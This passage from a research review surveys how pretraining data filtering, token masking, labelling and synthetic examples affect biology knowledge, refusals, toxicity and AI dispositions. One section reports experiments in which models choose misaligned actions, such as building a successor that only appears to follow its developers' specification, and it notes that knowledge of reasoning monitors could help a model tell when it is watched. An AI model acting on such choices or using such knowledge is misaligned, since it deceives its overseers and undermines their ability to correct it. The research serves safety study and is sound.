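Steering is even easier to undo, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. A company that hosts its own model can keep the steering on and may gain from having trained on some toxic text. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model would then score 46.08 for toxicity, about 50% higher than the clean model's 31.15.

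## Removing factual knowledge

Filters have worked better against dangerous facts than against toxic language. The strongest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered training data to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models resisted learning it even when the researchers later trained them on the subject at length. But they could still use the same facts when these were in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model has a search tool.

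### Training models without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their training text was filtered. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions.

The word list contained 6,178 terms, and the strong filter removed every document with at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage, about 35 million of 410 million, and 9.36% in the second. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the second stage and kept nearly half of them. The researchers replaced the removed documents with these, so the model still trained on about as much science. A third version used the classifier in both stages. All the models, filtered or not, trained on the same number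 of tokens.

The researchers measured what the models knew about the subject with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge, so a low score suggests that a model would be little help with a weapon but doesn't measure this directly.

The test is also easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and three other models got at least half the questions right without seeing them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the four answers together. They calculate the probability the model gives each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

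The last column of the table is an average of four tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Harder version | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the second stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list with classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

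On the harder version, all the filtered models scored near chance. The strong filter lowered general ability by only half a point. The weaker filters appear to have raised it, but most of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models stayed 9 or 10 points above chance. They may have learned some of the biology from documents that the filter missed, or they may have been good at ruling out wrong answers. Another experiment by the same team supports the second explanation. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology documents with false facts, expecting that training on them would lower scores further, but it often raised them. False documents can't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

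The filtered models might also have done badly because they had been trained on fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 practice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

The filter used by Chen and colleagues, which also covered chemical and nuclear weapons, had a smaller effect, lowering their model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. By the same calculation, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 46% of the advantage on the full WMDP-Bio test, lowering the score from 52.8% to 39.9%. The two results are therefore closer than the drops in score suggest. Chen and colleagues did not use the harder version of the test, on which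 the models of O'Brien and colleagues fell to chance.

The Anthropic team also found that a filter's accuracy on artificial examples is a poor guide to how well it works. They tested six ways of detecting harmful documents on examples written by language models, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Using the smaller classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the artificial examples, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to capture in a prompt.

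### Why facts are easier to remove

A model can infer race from many other details and assemble an insult from ordinary words, but it has fewer ways to reconstruct a precise scientific fact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns such facts from a small subset of its training documents, and therefore expect filters to work better on facts than on behavioral tendencies. For example, scientists discovered by experiment how a particular mutation affects a virus. A model that has not read their papers would have to work out the effect from general biology, which often isn't enough.

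Filtering may still leave other sources for a fact, depending on how often the fact appears in the training data. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones. At that rate, if 1,000 documents mentioned a fact, about 20 would remain. That could be enough for a model to learn it, since Merullo and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model usually knew which constellation a star belonged to after seeing the two together about 21 times on average. If only 50 documents mentioned the fact, about one would remain. Filters should therefore work better on obscure details than on facts that textbooks and news reports repeat.

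Larger models might need fewer examples to learn a fact, or might infer more of what is missing. The evidence so far is encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens became more effective as models grew. But a dangerous project also takes general skills, such as planning experiments and interpreting their results, which a model can learn from harmless science. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

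### Retraining on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models would stay ignorant by training them on the kind of text that the filter removes. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test, but it quickly undid the protection in a model treated with circuit breaking, a method meant to scramble the processing of a harmful subject. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to hide a capability without erasing it.

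O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is less than a thousandth of the pretraining data, and someone who can retrain a model briefly can usually afford to continue. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But the researchers don't know how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, and nobody has measured how much harder filtering makes it to restore the knowledge.

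Their models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger. The models handled only text and had no chatbot training. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the biology when it was supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

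Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, even though the abstract contained the answer. It therefore compensates for a weakness of filtering, but filtering holds up better against retraining. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A model with a search tool can put such passages into its own prompt. Much of the text filters remove comes from the public web, so the model may be able to find it again. A person could use the same tool to look up a single fact, but a novice would gain more from a model that could compare many papers, judge which were reliable and explain how they applied to a new problem. The test did not measure this ability, since each answer was in a single abstract. A filtered model might do worse at such work because it lacks background knowledge,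 but it would keep the general ability to read and reason, which filters are meant to preserve. As models get better at doing their own research, what they remember from training will probably matter less.

The developer of a closed model can limit what its search tool retrieves, but people who run an open-weight model can connect it to any tool they like.

### Access for trusted users

Because a model can use facts from its prompt, the developer of a closed model can also give the removed knowledge to selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive papers in a private database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then have access to the papers, while the general public would use the same model without them. Researchers would still depend on the model finding the right paper, and it might use that paper less well than a model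 trained on the subject.

Anthropic and AE Studio, a research company, have tested a method called GRAM for confining such knowledge to removable parameters. They add a separate group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but training changes only the virology neurons. The developer can later delete any combination of the groups, so one training run with four subjects can produce 16 versions of the model.

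In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and a separate test found it about as hard to undo by retraining. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. When Anthropic published the results, it had not used the method in any released model and said it might never do so.

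### The cost to biologists and doctors

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much to miss as little as possible. In the same test on labelled documents, 56% of the documents the word list flagged were harmless. The classifier also had a low threshold, removing any document with a passage it rated more than about 1% likely to be relevant.

A random sample of what the classifier removed included a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A model loses little without these, but the sample also included medical texts on topics a doctor would want a model to know about: a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an article on combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria.

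The general tests measure little of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry and biology with the filter they chose, but these subjects showed the largest losses when filtering was too aggressive.

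Better filters could keep some of this material in the training data while leaving the model almost as ignorant of the sensitive content. With the strong filter, the score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents in the second stage, the score was 44.8%, and the model still did little better than chance on the harder biology test. O'Brien and colleagues see the remaining errors as an engineering problem.

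Even a perfect filter would make a model less useful to virologists, because some of the facts that help people develop weapons also help them develop vaccines. A developer has to decide whether keeping those facts from everyone else justifies the loss to virologists, or find a safe way to give specialists access.

### What developers report

Developers rarely publish enough detail to show how they make that choice. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially dangerous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes that statement and also quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complaining that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering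 said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results.

Reports from 2026 are no more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information, but its section on training data says nothing about a biology filter. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its data-cleaning methods without saying what the classifiers detect.

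Anthropic says more about the safeguards it adds after training. Its February 2026 risk report describes classifiers that screen conversations about chemical and biological weapons, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the models' parameters. Pretraining filters are not on the list, although one entry is redacted. Any filtering Anthropic did had not left its models ignorant of biology, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which human experts scored 22%.

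Anthropic's way of giving specialists access also depends on keeping the knowledge in the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block high-risk biology, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. If Anthropic had filtered everything the safeguards block out of the training data, relaxing them would give the scientists little.

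Screening conversations can also get in the way of legitimate research, but a developer can correct the screening without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company consulted experts, rewrote its classifier's rules, and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless uses. That flexibility is a good reason to rely mainly on screening for a closed model. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that option.

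## Refusing questions about a subject the model was never taught

A chatbot that never learned virology can still make up an answer to a question about viruses, so a developer who filters out a dangerous subject will usually want the model to refuse questions about it too. When Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can learn to do this for factual knowledge, the model that learned to refuse best was one from which they had hidden the subject's vocabulary. Their result counts against the objection that a model has to know what is dangerous in order to refuse it. They trace that objection to *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), an essay about training an anti-racist language model, and the loss of toxicity detection in filtered models seems to support it.

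The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons research because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show much ability in dangerous subjects. Medicine was the forget domain, the subject a filter should keep a model from learning. It included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. Everything else was the retain domain, which the filter should leave intact. Within the retain domain, biology was most at risk from the filter because it is so close to medicine.

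### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Models can learn a subject from short passages in documents about other things, as GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases in English pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the writer says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no imbecile. Deleting French documents would not have kept GPT-2 from learning French, and also deleting every English page with a French phrase would have removed a great deal of English.

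Medical text is scattered in the same way. Rathi and Radford trained their models on a collection of educational web pages, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Another 37% were more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so contained some medical tokens, but no more than one-tenth. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would remove as much non-medical text as medical text and still leave medical phrases in many other pages.

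Token-level filtering deals with those phrases one token at a time. The version that leaves medical tokens in the model's context is called loss masking, and its loss on a text is:

*L* = −Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *cₜ*)

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, *cₜ* is the text before it, and *mₜ* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Given "the doctor prescribed amoxicillin before lunch", the model is not trained to predict "amoxicillin", but it still uses the word as context when predicting "before lunch". It may therefore learn something about "amoxicillin" from how the word helps to predict later ones. The other version, removal, prevents this by also replacing "amoxicillin" with a placeholder.

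Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool to break down an existing model's activations into thousands of features, and found about 600 that responded to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions and takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining to run.

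In models with 521 million parameters, the extra precision of token filtering meant that it could worsen predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did while doing less damage to predictions of biology papers. But when the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removed more harmless text, so the model had to be larger to recover what it lost.

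### How little medicine the models learned

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of filtering, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to training with 7,000 times less computation, and filtering documents was equivalent to training with about 30 times less.

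These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The amount of training text grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with about the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 7,000). With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters.

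The slowdown grew with scale because filtered models improved more slowly on medical text as training computation increased. A model's loss falls as a power of that computation, and the power was smaller for filtered models. Later researchers found that the effect of filtering also grew with model size in other settings. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports this for models of protein sequences with up to three billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. It also cites the same trend in language models with up to five billion parameters from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GRAM.

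It is uncertain how far the trend continues, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Loss on medical text is only a proxy for medical ability, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside medicine, except that token filtering made scores slightly worse in biology. Token filtering also made correct free-form answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid,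 all three filtered models wrote about cold weather.

Anyone who has the parameters may be able to reverse this ignorance with little fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token removal, or roughly a thousandth of 1% of the pretraining text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* largely withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but that paper tested their answers to biology questions, and a model may learn to predict the style of medical papers long before it learns much medicine.

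Glarou and Jaggi raised the number of tokens required to about two million by adding active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This barely affected its predictions of other text.

### Training the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested refusal on four versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter model, all already trained as chatbots: an unfiltered baseline and versions made with document filtering, loss masking and token removal. They fine-tuned each version to give a one-sentence refusal to health questions that people often type into search engines, and to respond normally to a general set of instructions with the medical ones removed. They then tried the models on new examples of both kinds, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals,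 and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the baseline, while the model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the baseline. Neither showed a notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction between health and general questions, and refused both at almost the same rate.

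Token removal doubled the refusal rate, so the baseline refused at most half the health questions. A commercial developer would train its model to refuse far more reliably than that, which might shrink the advantage of token removal. Still, removal made refusal easier to learn from limited training in the experiment, which answers the objection that an ignorant model can't learn to refuse at all.

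The failure of document filtering depended partly on how the researchers taught refusal. They also tried training the models to output a single special marker instead of a written refusal. The token-removal model again refused far more health questions than the baseline did. This time the document-filtered model rarely refused general questions, and it refused only slightly fewer health questions than the baseline.

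### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Hiding a subject from a model makes questions about it easier to refuse, Rathi and Radford suggest, because the model learns to separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. A question about an arterial thrombus contains words that token removal kept out of training, so the model can learn to refuse questions that contain such words. But toxic language mostly uses ordinary words in a harmful way. A model trained on few insults has still seen all the words in "people like you should go back where you came from", so it can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize the sentence as toxic.

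The results for loss masking fit this account. The model trained with loss masking still received medical words as context, so they were more familiar to it than to the model trained with token removal, and it refused about as often as the baseline. The account doesn't explain as easily why the document-filtered model refused so many general questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, had already found a similar mechanism in Meta's Llama 2 7B. When a model doesn't know the answers to some of its fine-tuning questions, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with questions it doesn't know. It then guesses the same way on other unfamiliar questions. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar one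 was B or C. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C.

In another test, they labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when it didn't know the answer. A second model received just as many "I don't know" labels, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on what it knew. In the medical experiment, the health questions were unfamiliar to the model with token removal and the correct response was always a refusal, so refusing was the natural response for it to learn to give when it didn't know the answer.

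More recent work shows that a model's internal signal of whether a name is familiar can drive its refusals. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-12B about people and places while steering its activations along a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered it for unknown names from 73% to zero. However, only this model, of the twelve in the study, refused without special training. The others could often separate real names from invented ones internally but answered anyway, so a developer still has to teach a filtered model to refuse when it doesn't recognise a subject.

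If the model refuses because a subject is unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it knows little about, such as an obscure craft. The refusal test would probably have missed this, since most of its general instructions concern everyday matters.

### Telling questions apart within a subject

Rathi and Radford found that probes could separate medical tokens from non-medical ones nearly as well in their filtered models as in the baseline, and the gap closed as the models grew. But probes that sorted medical papers into neurology and infectious disease did substantially worse in the models with token filtering than in the baseline or the document-filtered model. A model can evidently detect that two subjects are unfamiliar even when it distinguishes poorly between them.

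The researchers ran this second test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters. Small models with token filtering were also worse at the easier test, so larger ones might do better. But the result is what the familiarity account predicts. Such a model can refuse all medical questions, but it has no good basis for answering whether lung cancer can be cured while refusing to explain how to make a disease more infectious.

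A study of the opposite approach suggests that knowledge helps with this finer distinction. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained existing models further on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent, as it always is for users. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions after ordinary refusal training, but only 33 after training with the marker method.

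Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge was responsible by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous fine-tuning examples from 30% to 100%. They measured how selective the refusals were with the formula 1 − *h*/*d*, where *h* is the refusal rate on harmless questions and *d* the rate on dangerous ones. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only dangerous questions scores 1. Across 24 runs, models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective (correlation 0.54).

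These findings don't contradict Rathi and Radford, because the tasks differ. Their models had to separate medicine from everything else, which a model never taught medicine can do by detecting unfamiliar words. The models in the marker study had to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology, where many of the words are the same. However, the Qwen model already answered 79% of the hazardous questions correctly before the experiment, so the study doesn't show how a model that had never learned the subject would behave. The method also suits only closed models, because anyone with the parameters could insert the marker and get the hazardous answers.

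Refusing out of ignorance also prepares a model poorly for refusing harmful requests on subjects it does know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using matched questions such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and a request for the private number of a real person. The two kinds of refusal shifted the models' activations in similar directions. But a probe trained to separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones was only 58% to 63% accurate at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests was 80% to 86% accurate at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

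### From medicine to dangerous biology

Medicine was probably easier to recognise than the knowledge a developer would actually want to remove, because it is a broad subject with a large vocabulary of its own. A question about making a virus spread more easily may contain only words such as "mutation", "host" and "transmission", which a model would know from harmless biology. If the filter removed only the most dangerous passages, the question might still look familiar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the research so far that filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity.

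A developer could respond by filtering more broadly, until the forget domain has a vocabulary of its own. The model would then refuse more harmless questions and be less useful to biologists. The refusal test doesn't show how much less useful, because its harmless questions were general instructions. Rathi and Radford did not report whether the model with token removal also refused questions about ordinary biology, the subject closest to the one it had been taught to refuse.

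A user can also make an unfamiliar subject more familiar by pasting a paper into the prompt. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* don't show whether a model trained to refuse would still do so then, because the models tested had no chatbot training. Rathi and Radford recommend keeping other safeguards for this reason. They expect that a model will write down more of its reasoning if it has to work out a missing subject step by step, which would give a separate classifier more text for spotting a dangerous request.

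## Removing, labelling or rewriting text that shapes dispositions

A developer who wants a model to know nothing about virology can keep virology out of its training text. It is harder to decide what to leave out to make a model polite, honest or unwilling to help with fraud. A model can learn these dispositions, or behavioural tendencies, from a much wider range of text than it needs to learn any one fact. Filtering does change some dispositions, but in most comparisons so far developers have done better by keeping harmful text and labelling it, by rewriting it, or by adding examples of good behaviour.

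### Why facts and dispositions may differ

O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction to explain conflicting results. Filtering had kept their own models ignorant of dangerous biology, but Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues had found that models trained on cleaner text could be harder to make safe. A precise scientific fact appears in few sources, so filtering can keep a model from learning it, but a model needs no specialised knowledge to insult someone or try to help a burglar. Removing the worst examples of such behaviour doesn't prevent it, and may leave the model with a poorer understanding of what to avoid.

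They tested the idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter chatbots from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The researchers attacked both and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. The filtered chatbot resisted fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it did substantially worse when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well here, although harmless fine-tuning had quickly undone it in the biology experiments.

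This comparison supports the hypothesis but can't prove it. The chatbots were small, and their filter differed from the biology filter in many ways besides its target. A better filter for harmful content might have had a larger effect.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or behaviour from a model after training, also suggests that models store facts and toxicity differently. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. For dangerous knowledge, they adapted a standard method that pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on ordinary text unchanged. The same training objective reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

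To reduce toxicity, they then trained probes to find a toxicity direction *uᵢ* at each of nine layers, and penalised the model for the sum of (*hᵢ*·*uᵢ*)², where *hᵢ* is its activation at layer *i* on a toxic text. The penalty is zero only when the activations are at right angles to the toxicity direction at all nine layers. A single direction would not have been enough, because in the model they examined most closely, Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at different layers mostly had cosines below 0.5 with each other. Training with this penalty reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

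These models had already learned both the facts and the toxic language, so the experiment doesn't show what a pretraining filter would do. Knowledge also wasn't always easy to remove. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method for removing dangerous knowledge scored zero on a measure that combines forgetting with general ability, which happens when a model does no better than guessing on general questions.

### Removing and adding text about AI

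*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which O'Brien also worked on, provides a more direct test. The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model told that it is an AI assistant might draw on this writing to predict how it should act. The researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people an AI is supposed to serve.

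They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a slightly different final stage of training. For the second, they used word lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining ones. The third and fourth models received the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers, lectures and stories. These showed AI systems facing a dilemma and choosing the misaligned action in one model's set and the aligned action in the other's. Both sets included explanations of why the AI had rejected the alternative.

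To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas based on texts about AI safety. In one, the model must design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or have it keep the model's own values and only appear to follow the specification. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

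| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices by almost a third on the first set of questions and by nearly half on the second. Adding good examples cut them by four-fifths or more on both. Doing both had about the same effect as adding good examples alone.

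The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The researchers presented each question's two options in both orders, so a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI picked it 51% of the time, so it may have become less decided rather than learned to prefer misaligned actions. On the held-out questions, the documents made no difference.

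### What the AI experiment means for the hypothesis

Filtering can evidently change a disposition, at least in a base model, so the hypothesis has to be weaker than the claim that filters remove knowledge and leave dispositions unchanged.

The filter may have worked partly because text about AI is easy to find. It uses words such as "robot" and "artificial intelligence", much as biology papers use the names of viruses, whereas people can write insults in almost any words. The disposition was also tied to a particular subject, so a filter could remove most of the documents from which a model could learn what AI systems supposedly do.

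But ignorance affects choices differently from factual questions. If a model hasn't learned how to modify a virus, it will probably give a useless answer, which is what the developer wants. If it hasn't read about AI systems facing a dilemma, it still has to choose an option, and it will do so based on whatever else it has read. The filtered model chose the misaligned action less often, perhaps because most of the remaining text treats deception and theft as wrong. A developer who only removes text has little control over what the model bases its choices on instead. The good examples gave the model something specific to follow, which would explain why they reduced misaligned choices so much more than filtering did.

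Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering, mainly to remove text that would help a model misbehave successfully. Their example is a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching. How monitoring works is a kind of knowledge, so the original hypothesis would also predict that a filter could remove it.

Multiple-choice questions are a limited test of how an AI would behave with tools and a long task. The researchers also trained each model only once. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point increase from bad examples might be.

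### Bad examples after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The influence of pretraining weakened but did not disappear. The unfiltered model and the model with good examples were both instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

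The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one, with or without that instruction. Li and colleagues similarly found that models exposed to toxic posts responded better to correction, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result. The documents may also have taught the model about the dilemmas. They described both options and the reasons for each, which could have made it easier for post-training to teach the model which option to take.

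The benefit seems to depend on when the bad examples are added. In further experiments, the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining, and some versions of this left models more misaligned even after post-training. Good examples helped whether they were added throughout pretraining or only at the end. After post-training, models given them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given them only in a final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic documents. A developer could therefore try training an existing base model on good examples without repeating all of pretraining.

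Exposure can also make later failures worse. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this with artificial tasks that each had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version a small model saw in pretraining, trained it to use the aligned one, and then trained it on the misaligned version of a single task. For an easy task, the earlier exposure hardly affected how far the bad behaviour spread. For a harder task, more exposure made it spread further, with the amount of spread relative to the change in the task itself rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

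### Labelling text instead of removing it

If a model benefits from harmful text but shouldn't imitate it, a developer can keep the text and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training. They split each document into sentences, scored every sentence with an automated classifier, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then learns to predict the whole sequence by maximising

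log *p*(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …)

where *xᵢ* is a sentence and *cᵢ* its marker. It learns what tends to follow each marker, but both kinds of sentence teach it grammar and facts. When people use the model, the software starts its output with the "good" marker. Train then mask, the method from fairness research, likewise enters the same value for everyone after a model has learned from the protected attribute.

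Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and scored a sample of each model's output. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. They also tried to stop models from revealing personal information and from writing Python code that broke a standard style guide. In all three tasks, filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output. But for personal information and code style, it damaged the models' general predictions more than any other method. The researchers measured this damage by how far a model's predictions differed from those of a much larger OpenAI model.

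Conditional training kept more of the models' abilities. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it did slightly better than ordinary training. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, it came closest to ordinary training. Both results fit the idea that a model can learn useful things from a sentence it should never write.

Unlikelihood training, another method in the same study, penalised the model for giving a high probability to tokens in bad sentences, much like the penalty Coalson and colleagues later used. It made models the hardest to provoke into toxic language but much worse at the last-word test, and it reduced personal information only slightly.

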